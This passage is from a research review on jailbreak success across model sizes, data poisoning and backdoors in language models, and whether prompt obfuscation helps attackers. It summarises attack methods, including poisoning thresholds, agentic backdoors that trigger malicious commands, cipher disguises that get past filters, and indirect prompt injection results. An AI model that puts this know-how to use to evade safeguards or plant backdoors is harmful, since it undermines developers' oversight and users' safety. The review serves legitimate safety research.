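The reversal in GPT-5 also appears in the larger set of 1,200 poems, where verse multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 5.9 for the full model and 1.8 for nano. But gpt-oss, from the same company, has the expected order in both sets, with the larger model harder to attack, and so does Llama 4 in the larger set. In Qwen3, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on the set of 20 poems but better on the 1,200. The spread among Gemini models shrank from 25 points in the smaller set to 2 points in the larger.

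Bisconti and colleagues also say the Claude and Grok families show similar trends, but Grok 4 was no more vulnerable than Grok 4 Fast in either set. Among the Claude models, Haiku's low rate fits the claim, but Sonnet was more vulnerable than Opus. The paradox is therefore clear in GPT-5, partly present in Claude and absent or negligible in the other five families once the sample is large enough.

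The researchers suggest that small models may fail to recognize a request written in figurative language, or may refuse when an input confuses them. They didn't measure comprehension, and they counted harmless but irrelevant replies as safe, so they can't tell which explanation is right. ASR differed far more between developers than between model sizes. On the 1,200 poems, it averaged 5.2% for Anthropic's models and 72.0% for DeepSeek's.

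### Small models under simple and elaborate attacks

Among the 59 small models that Wang and colleagues tested, size had almost no correlation with average attack success rate (+0.11, which could easily be chance). But larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks built on elaborate prompts that a model has to follow. The correlations for these attacks were +0.44 and +0.50, and both remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

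The larger version of StableLM 2 was much better at refusing plain requests than the smaller one, but it was easier to attack with elaborate prompts. On plain requests, the ASR was 75.7% for the 1.6B chat version and 18.6% for the 12B version, consistent with the usual expectation that larger models are safer. Under one elaborate attack, the ASR was 65.7% for the 1.6B version and 85.7% for the 12B version, and under the other it was 80.0% and 94.3%.

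One of the elaborate attacks worked better on larger SmolLM2 models. It never succeeded at 135 million parameters, but succeeded on 34.3% of requests at 360 million and 61.4% at 1.7 billion. Plain requests showed no such trend, succeeding 47.1%, 52.9% and 44.3% of the time at the same three sizes. In the earlier SmolLM family, even plain requests succeeded more often on the larger model, with rates of 48.6% at 135 million parameters and 71.4% at 1.7 billion.

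These reversals probably arise partly because less capable models cannot answer complicated attacks properly. The model families that best resisted these attacks also gave the least relevant answers to them, as rated by a separate model. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on more text were generally less vulnerable to plain requests (correlation −0.49), but this did not hold for one of the two complicated attacks (+0.15). More training data seems to help a model recognise an obvious request but not resist a complicated one.

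These results conflict with Pal's in two model families. Under jailbreak prompts written by people, Wang and colleagues found that ASR rose from 14.9% to 31.1% between the 0.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5, and from 7.4% to 16.9% between the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2. In Pal's study, ASR fell by about 20 points between Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B, and by about 12 points between the same two Llama models. The two studies' plain rates for Qwen2.5-0.5B were almost identical (12.9% and 11.8%), so the disagreement probably comes from the jailbreak prompts, the sampling settings or how the judges scored jailbroken answers. The small-model study used only 70 requests, so a single request can change a model's rate by as much as 1.4 points.

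### The cost of an attack

An attack may succeed equally often on two models and still cost more on one of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured cost as the number of arithmetic operations that an attack had used, on average, by the time it succeeded on half of the requests. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with up to ten attempts per request:

| Attack and measure | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
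| Gradient attack: ASR | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Gradient attack: trillions of operations | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model: ASR | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated rewriting: trillions of operations | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Jailbreak templates: ASR | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Jailbreak templates: trillions of operations | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues emphasise that the largest model cost 20 times as much to breach as the smallest, and say that ASR stayed similar across sizes, but these two statements describe different attacks. The 20-fold increase was for the gradient attack, whose ASR fell from 99% to 73%. For the two attacks whose ASR stayed similar, the cost rose only 2.5-fold and 2.8-fold.

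Much of the 20-fold increase also arises because the study measures attacks by the compute they use. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (pieces of text) takes about 2NL operations. The same attack steps therefore use about 15 times as much compute on a model that is 15 times as large, even if the model is no more resistant. Additional resistance accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.3. The total also includes the judge, which stayed the same size, so the total for attacks that use less compute could grow more slowly than the target model's size.

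An attacker can save some computing by preparing the attack on a small model. The gradient attack, when optimised on Qwen2.5-0.5B, succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. More computing did little to raise the rate, which never came close to half.

Allowing ten attempts can also hide a size gradient that appears with one. In Pal's test, which allowed one response per request, Qwen2.5-0.5B and 7B differed by about 20 points under jailbreak. With ten attempts at the jailbreak templates, they differed by 5 points. If each attempt succeeded independently at Pal's rates, ten attempts would succeed on more than 99% of requests for both models. A persistent attacker would then find them almost equally easy to breach, although the smaller one would fail in fewer attempts.

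### Findings by attack, family and metric

The table groups the main results by type of attack and by how ASR changes as models in a family get larger. It includes the DeepSeek-trained models cited by Pal, on which a gradient attack succeeded more often as size increased.

| Attack | ASR falls | Little change | ASR rises, or rises and then falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Qwen2.5 and Llama (to 72B), StableLM | SmolLM2 | SmolLM |
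| Newly generated harmful requests | gpt-oss | Qwen3.5 | Gemma-3 |
| Jailbreak prompts in ordinary language | Qwen2.5 and Llama (to 72B) | Qwen2.5 (to 7B, ten attempts) | Qwen2.5 and Llama (to 3B), StableLM, SmolLM2 |
| Gradient attacks | Qwen2.5 | | DeepSeek-trained models |
| Poems (1,200) | gpt-oss, Llama 4, Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | GPT-5, Claude |
| Instructions planted in an agent's material | | | Qwen3 |

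Neither the type of attack nor the model family determines whether larger models are easier or harder to attack. Poems appear in all three columns, and OpenAI's two model families show opposite trends. Under jailbreak prompts, Qwen2.5 also appears in all three columns, depending on the range of sizes, the prompts and the number of attempts. Larger Qwen2.5 models took more effort to attack even where ASR barely changed.

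Studies disagree partly because they test different ranges of model size. Below about 3 billion parameters, larger models are often better at following a complicated attack, which can raise the attack success rate (ASR). A comparison from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters also includes differences in safety training and serving, which may favour the largest model. Mazeika and colleagues found no size effect within model families, but their smallest models had 7 billion parameters, so they left out most of the range in which models may be too weak to follow an attack.

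The expected gradient is the better guess for plain requests, at least when one of the models is large. It is a poor guess for elaborate jailbreaks on small models, where low ASR may only mean that the model failed to understand the request. The Gemma-3 and GPT-5 results are harder to explain. The smallest Gemma-3 model could understand and refuse at least some requests that the largest one answered, so the developer's training choices are a more likely cause than the small model's inability to understand. Nobody has yet measured whether GPT-5 nano understood the poems.

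## Model size and poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. Researchers can study this by training models of several sizes themselves, which avoids some of the problems of comparing finished models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack took about the same number of documents at every model size tested. If the attacker had to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data instead, larger models should be harder to poison, because they learn from more data.

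### Percentages and absolute numbers

As the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* explains, earlier work assumed that attackers must poison a certain percentage of the data. A common guideline for pretraining is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with P parameters learns from 20P tokens. An attacker who needs a share s of the data must then supply

poisoned tokens = 20 × s × P

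which grows in proportion to model size. At 0.1%, a share used in earlier experiments, the attacker needs 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. Planting that much text is hard, so the risk should fall as models grow.

Suppose instead that the attack needs a fixed number of documents N, with an average length of d tokens. The share is then

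s = N × d / (20 × P)

and it halves whenever the model doubles in size. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two assumptions for documents of that length:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of the data | Share filled by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
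| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

### Results at four sizes

Souly and colleagues trained models of these four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

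The researchers were trying to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish only when the input contained a particular trigger. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every size by the end of training.

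The 13-billion-parameter model had learned from nearly 22 times as much data as the smallest one, yet 250 documents were enough to poison either. The percentage of training data needed therefore fell by a factor of nearly 22. This contradicts the expectation that poisoning gets harder as models grow. Souly and colleagues argue that it gets easier in practice, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents.

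The result doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable to each poisoned document, which would mean they needed fewer documents. The charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, contain a slight hint of this. With 250 documents, the smallest model was affected last and least, with a final increase of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. But the 2-billion-parameter model was affected first, and with 500 documents the results for all four sizes overlapped. The test could also have missed a twofold difference between sizes. If one size needed 120 documents and another 240, the same runs would have succeeded and failed.

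When larger models are trained on more data, keeping the percentage of poison constant also gives them more poison, and a tester can easily mistake this larger dose for greater vulnerability. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing poison that favoured one company over a competitor. When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, it raised the preference for the favoured company by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest, but the largest model was also trained on 20 times as much poison. At 0.1%, the effect was between 18 and 21 points at every size.

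### Why dilution had so little effect

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of scale offset each other. Larger models learn from more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. If the two effects are about equally strong, the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same.

When they varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, the backdoor still appeared after the model had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents. This suggests that, at least over this range, dilution had little effect for greater sample efficiency to offset. They did not train the largest model on the smallest model's data, so the main experiment can't separate the effects of dilution and sample efficiency over the full range.

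Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer another possible reason, based on a simple mathematical classifier. When the share of poisoned data π is small, the strength of the trigger α that an attack needs grows as

α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the model's internal features are fixed
α ∝ π^(−1/4) if the model learns its own features

Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original value would therefore require a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Modern networks learn their own features, which may help explain why tiny shares are enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the second formula requires a stronger trigger as the share falls, and Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size.

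### Fine-tuning and further clean training

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with poisoned examples meant to make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. On the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples, and GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

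The threshold varies with the behaviour, the model and the stage of training, so 250 is not a general constant. The finding is only that the threshold depends little on the amount of clean data.

A backdoor can also fade with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with poisoned data that made it switch from English to German. Once the attack succeeded almost every time, they trained the model on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They tested only three mixtures, which is too few to determine what makes a backdoor last.

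The main pretraining experiment has other limits. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the instruction and safety training that a commercial model goes through. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The later pretraining studies by Graf and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, described below, used smaller models, so they can't settle whether it holds for larger ones.

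Percentages remain useful for measuring general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised a model's perplexity on ordinary text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a changed with model size and during training. This kind of damage has no trigger, and Halder and colleagues poisoned larger shares of the training data than backdoor studies usually do.

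### The same poison at different sizes

Researchers have to give every model the same data to find out whether larger models learn more from each poisoned example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues did this for fine-tuning in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), a year before Souly and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Every model received the same training sets, so neither the number nor the percentage of harmful examples varied with model size.

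Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. Bowen and colleagues scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and estimated how the increase in that score after fine-tuning depended on the logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.063 after five passes through the data (p = 0.001). If they used natural logarithms, the score of a model ten times as large would rise by about 0.15 more. The slope was also positive for political bias (0.040, p = 0.022). For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, it was 0.024, which could be due to chance (p = 0.129).

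Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible to harmful fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma-2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the exception may be due more to that model than to the larger ones. They suggest one possible reason that larger models are generally more susceptible, which is that they learn more from each example, but add that safety training might also be easier to remove from them. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

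The 24 models also differed in more than size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, avoided this by pretraining three Qwen3 models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same poison in 0.1% of them. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent and tested whether a trigger made it run a malicious command. They scored each request best-of-32:

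| Parameters | ASR with one kind of trigger | ASR with another kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The larger models were more vulnerable to the same documents, a reversal that Souly and colleagues did not find. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Some of the increase could also come from larger models being better at producing a working command of any kind, a form of the capability effect seen with elaborate jailbreaks.

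Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish experiment used. When they reduced the number to 2,500, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command for only 1.4% of requests with the second kind of trigger. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that teaching a model a harmful action that has to survive later training can take many more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish.

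Graf and colleagues found that later training had the opposite effect on their larger models. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the preference it had learned from the data with 0.1% poison, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor, while Graf and colleagues tested a preference with no trigger. Ordinary training might overwrite such a preference more easily because the preference can affect any answer, whereas clean data rarely or never contains a backdoor's trigger. Neither study tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in model design, training data and poison dose.

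### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger. Both the old assumption and the sample-efficiency explanation rule this out, because they hold that clean data can only weaken poison or leave it unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German when a certain name appeared in the prompt. On their own, these examples had no effect. With 100,000 clean examples added, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training doesn't explain the result.

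In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples made the model adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers, and adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating at tasks, paired with an instruction that encouraged cheating, and then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. When the training set contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they made up only a fifth of a training set of the same size, the rate was 15.7%.

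Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger and the type of task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. With m poisoned and n clean examples, the predicted strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

strength = 1 / (1 + b/m + b/(a + q × n))

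Here q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and b represent how strongly the original model resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and b = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the strength stays at 0.03.

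The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Replacing all the clean examples in the German experiment with general instructions removed the effect, although similar data still raised misalignment slightly in the cheating experiment. The model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor, however much clean data was mixed in. The formula predicts that poisoned examples alone should never work, but a Gemma model learned the backdoor from 50,000 of them without any clean examples.

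With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the German backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of them were poisoned, and absent when all of them were. The percentage does matter here, but raising it can weaken the attack. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and their two language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size.

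## Prompt obfuscation: when disguise does not help the attacker

A heavier disguise does not always raise the attack success rate (ASR), although testers often expect a disguised request to be more dangerous than a plain one. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, models may become more vulnerable as requests move further from their safety training data, but this is not the only factor that affects ASR.

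A disguise can fail in three ways, each of which lowers one factor in the decomposition h = u × c × k. The model may be unable to decode the request (lower u), it may refuse because of the disguise itself (lower c), or it may comply but give a worse answer than it would have given to a plain request (lower k).

Disguising a prompt can make a model's answers worse, prevent it from decoding the request, or prompt it to refuse. Researchers have observed all three effects directly, though in different models and often with harmless questions. The evidence is strongest for worse answers, because two studies measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Evidence of failed decoding comes mainly from a check of transcripts, and evidence that disguise itself prompts refusal comes mainly from four small models. Few studies measure the three effects separately, so explanations of why a disguised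 harmful request failed are usually conjecture.

### Failed decoding and refusal

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters responded to harmful requests disguised with either a light alteration or one of two full encodings. The light alteration succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, and its highest rate was 9.0%, on a Llama 3 model. One encoding averaged 0.4% and the other never succeeded. The full encodings therefore did worse than the light alteration, but only by a few percentage points. The comparison includes no plain requests, and it doesn't show whether the models refused the encoded requests or failed to decode them.

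Scoring can also make an encoded request look safer than it is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a test of 17 systems with the 20 prompt variations from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 unsafe requests. Four of the variations are encodings, and the others are writing styles, persuasion techniques and languages other than English. The scoring program decodes every response to an encoded request before the judge reads it. If a model gives a harmful answer in ordinary English, decoding turns that answer into nonsense, and the judge counts the attack as failed.

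Testers can encode harmless requests as well as harmful ones to find out whether a model refuses the harm or the disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their refusal rates differed by up to 57 percentage points on plain harmful requests but by only 8 on encoded ones. One model refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless encoded requests, although in plain text it had refused harmful requests 82 points more often than harmless ones. Another model still refused harmful requests 61 points more often when both kinds were encoded. A test with only encoded harmful requests would have given these two models the same score.

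Attacks of this kind surround the encoded text with instructions, so the researchers also tested unencoded requests inside the same instructions. The instructions caused the loss of discrimination on two of the four models, and the encoding itself caused it on a third. Some of the refusals may also have been the model's default response to text it couldn't read.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much worse a model's answers become when a jailbreak succeeds. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of baseline accuracy lost:

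jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy without any training or instruction to refuse the questions. J is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered, so refusals don't affect the tax.

Few people can judge whether a set of weapons instructions would work, so the researchers used biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They made Llama models refuse these questions, through instructions or further training, and then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, and the model's own safety training made it refuse 92.8% of them. To check that the strange wording wasn't causing errors, they kept only problems that the model could solve when the harmful objects were replaced with equally unusual harmless ones.

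Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak on this test had a tax of 91%, which implies that the model got only 8.5% of the answered problems right (93.9% × (1 − 0.91)). Even if this attack had got an answer to every problem, it would have produced fewer correct answers than an attack with no tax that got answers to only a fifth of them (18.8% of all problems). Ranking the two by how often the model answered would put the less useful attack first.

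The loss of accuracy varied widely between types of attack. It was close to zero for fine-tuning and for many-shot attacks, which show the model a long series of example conversations, but reached 92% for attacks in which a second model rewrites the request. On the hardest mathematics problems, translating the request cut accuracy by more than 40%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. There was no clear relationship between how often an attack obtained an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

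Rewriting a question may reduce the model's accuracy partly because it can remove information needed to solve the problem. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also told the rewriting model to change only the context and not the question itself. None of their eight attacks used a cipher, so translation was their closest test of a heavy disguise.

### Smaller losses in more capable models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology, and ran five Claude models. They tested one of these, Opus 4.6, a second time at its highest reasoning effort. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. These are the averages across the five benchmarks:

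| Model | Accuracy without jailbreak | Accuracy with jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, highest reasoning effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Complex ciphers reduced accuracy most in the weaker models, and the loss shrank gradually as capability rose. For attacks based on role-play or planted instructions, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that accuracy correlated closely with successful decoding (0.79). Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, but a few ciphers remained difficult for every model.

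Jailbreaks that added more text tended to cause larger losses (rank correlation 0.69), while the text's perplexity, a measure of how unusual it is, had no significant relationship with the loss. A tester who ranks disguises by how unlike ordinary prose they look may therefore not be ranking them by how hard they are to decode.

Multiple-choice questions understate the ability lost to disguise, because a model that decodes nothing can still guess. On graduate-level science questions with four options, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of 39.5%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the loss is 64.4%. The same adjustment raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort only from 5.5% to 7.6%, widening the gap between the models. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over all questions, so any refusal prompted by the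 disguise would usually have counted as lost ability.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement with capability. The tax was similarly high for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different attacks, and a stronger model can do better on a mostly cipher-based collection simply by decoding more of it. Keeping the best of ten prompts may also have favoured stronger models, which made better use of instructions to decode the text first. Zhu and colleagues tested only one family of models, so the trend may not apply to others.

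Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked as a biology research agent under nine jailbreaks. Its scores fell by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% on the multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak competes with the reasoning the task needs, but they did not test this explanation. The agent also kept reverting to plain text, which a monitor could have caught.

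A disguise that fails against one generation of models may therefore work on the next. If Haiku 4.5 can't decode a cipher, a red team will measure an ASR near zero and may drop the cipher from its tests. A later model that can decode it may be at a different point on the humped risk curve. Average accuracy under jailbreak rose from 40.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 76.5% for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort. If accuracy on harmful questions rose as much, compliance would have to fall by nearly half to keep the number of correct harmful answers the same. Compliance might well fall that far, since better understanding also helps a model refuse, but a red team can't learn whether it will by testing the older model.

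### Plain and disguised requests to coding agents

An attack on a coding agent succeeds only if the agent writes, and often runs, working code, so getting past a refusal is not enough. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared plain requests with five published attack methods on two such agents, OpenCodeInterpreter and one built on the ReAct design, using three sets of tasks. The attack methods did better than plain requests in only nine of the 30 comparisons.

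Only one of the five methods was mainly an obfuscation method. It had a lower success rate than plain requests in five of six comparisons:

| Agent and task | Success, plain | Success, disguised | Refusals, plain | Refusals, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter: running risky code | 55.5% | 38.0% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter: writing malware | 9.4% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 77.2% |
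| OpenCodeInterpreter: other malicious code | 18.7% | 29.1% | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| ReAct: running risky code | 56.7% | 19.4% | 11.4% | 53.9% |
| ReAct: writing malware | 65.6% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 63.1% |
| ReAct: other malicious code | 66.5% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 90.1% |

The same disguise failed in different ways on the two agents. For risky code, a program checked whether the harmful result had occurred. On the ReAct agent, the disguise lowered success by 37 points and raised refusals by 43, so refusals account for the whole fall. On OpenCodeInterpreter, refusals rose by only 5 points, while the share of attempts that the agent did not refuse but that still failed to produce the harmful result rose from 30% to 42%.

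When the task was to write malware, every disguised request that the agents didn't refuse produced irrelevant code, probably because the agents didn't understand the request. The disguise appeared to succeed only on the other malicious code, but that test was scored by keyword matching, which would have counted irrelevant code as a success too, so this may not be a real exception.

These comparisons gave each side one prompt per task, but Guo and colleagues also tested attacks that had more attempts. They built an automated attacker that chooses between attack methods, rewords requests and learns from failures over as many as 35 steps. It beat plain requests on every set of tasks, for example by 72.5% to 55.5% for risky code on OpenCodeInterpreter. On those same tasks, they gave four of the single methods up to three rounds. This raised the gradient attack from 54.7% to 59.1% and another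 optimisation method from 46.4% to 58.2%, both above the 55.5% for plain requests, which had only one try.

Extra tries alone can raise the rate for plain requests, as the resampling tests on Llama 2 showed. But repeating them here would probably have changed little, because OpenCodeInterpreter ran with random word choice turned off. A fair control would turn random word choice on for both plain and disguised requests and give each the same number of tries.

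### Obfuscation beside other strategies

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead AI agents with instructions planted in emails, web pages and other material that the agents read. The organisers used language models to label the strategies in each attempt. Attempts obfuscated with encoded or hidden text succeeded 3.4% of the time, which ranked 16th of 27 strategies. The success rate was about 3.2% across all attempts and 4.3% for the best strategy, which planted fake reasoning. Switching languages was near the bottom, at 1.9%.

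The competition doesn't show whether obfuscation made attacks more or less successful, because it had no control group of undisguised instructions. The average attempt also combined four strategies, so one success could count towards several strategies' success rates. Participants chose their own targets and how often to try, and they may have turned to obfuscation after simpler attempts failed. Some hid text to keep people from noticing it, which wouldn't necessarily make a model more likely to follow it.

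In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested fixed disguises alongside adaptive attacks. He used 7,826 harmful requests, and the targets included two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. One attack, a tree search, repeatedly rewrote a request based on the target's answers, while a persuasion attack reworded it once without feedback.

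The published rates don't reflect equal budgets. Each request went through six fixed disguises, and Franco counted each one as a separate attempt. A tree search could put many prompts to the target, but it counted as a single attempt. The last row of the table corrects for part of this by assuming that every success with a fixed disguise was on a different request, which gives the highest possible share of requests:

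| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Fixed disguises, per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Fixed disguises, per request (at most) | 1.02% | 0.22% |

On Opus 4.8, the tree search's advantage over the fixed disguises shrinks from 50-fold to about eightfold, but its larger number of prompts could still explain some of the remaining advantage. Persuasion is a fairer comparison because it used one prompt per request. It succeeded on more requests than the fixed disguises, even though the disguises had six tries.

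Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models. The results support this for the disguises and models tested, but they don't show why the disguises failed or whether plain requests would have done better. The fixed disguises included role-play and other framing as well as encodings, so the rate for encodings alone could be higher or lower than the average.

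In a later round, Franco tested Fable 5.1 with tree search and persuasion but not with the fixed disguises. Persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests, up from 0.42% for Fable 5. A different model wrote the attacks in that round, which may explain part of the increase. Still, the near-zero success rate of fixed disguises on Fable 5 is weak evidence that they would fail on Fable 5.1.

### Where disguise raises the success rate

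Other tests support the usual expectation that disguise helps the attacker. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) found that encoding attacks had consistently high success rates on most of the open models it covered. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the main exception. The models could decode harmful requests and then treat them as harmless. Reasoning models sometimes began to comply in their reasoning before correcting themselves, so their final answers could look safer than their reasoning.

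The coding-agent results suggest that attacks are more likely to beat plain requests when the model would otherwise refuse. OpenCodeInterpreter refused more than 80% of plain requests on two sets of tasks, where the five attack methods did better in seven of ten comparisons. In the other four combinations of agent and task, plain requests already succeeded more than half the time, and the attacks did better in only two of 20 comparisons, by about 3 points or less. Changing a request that already works mostly adds ways for it to fail.

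A disguise also has to remain readable to the model. A capable model can read verse, and in the poetry tests verse made GPT-5 more likely to give unsafe answers. On the five open models, the light alteration worked better for the attacker than the full encodings, but the test had no plain requests for comparison, so it isn't clear that the alteration helped at all.

Heavy disguises may be more useful against filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. Zhu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters with 25 harmful biology prompts. Some complex ciphers got 52–92% of exchanges past the filters, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks got almost nothing through. An exchange that passes the filters may still fail as an attack, because the model may refuse or give a useless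 answer.

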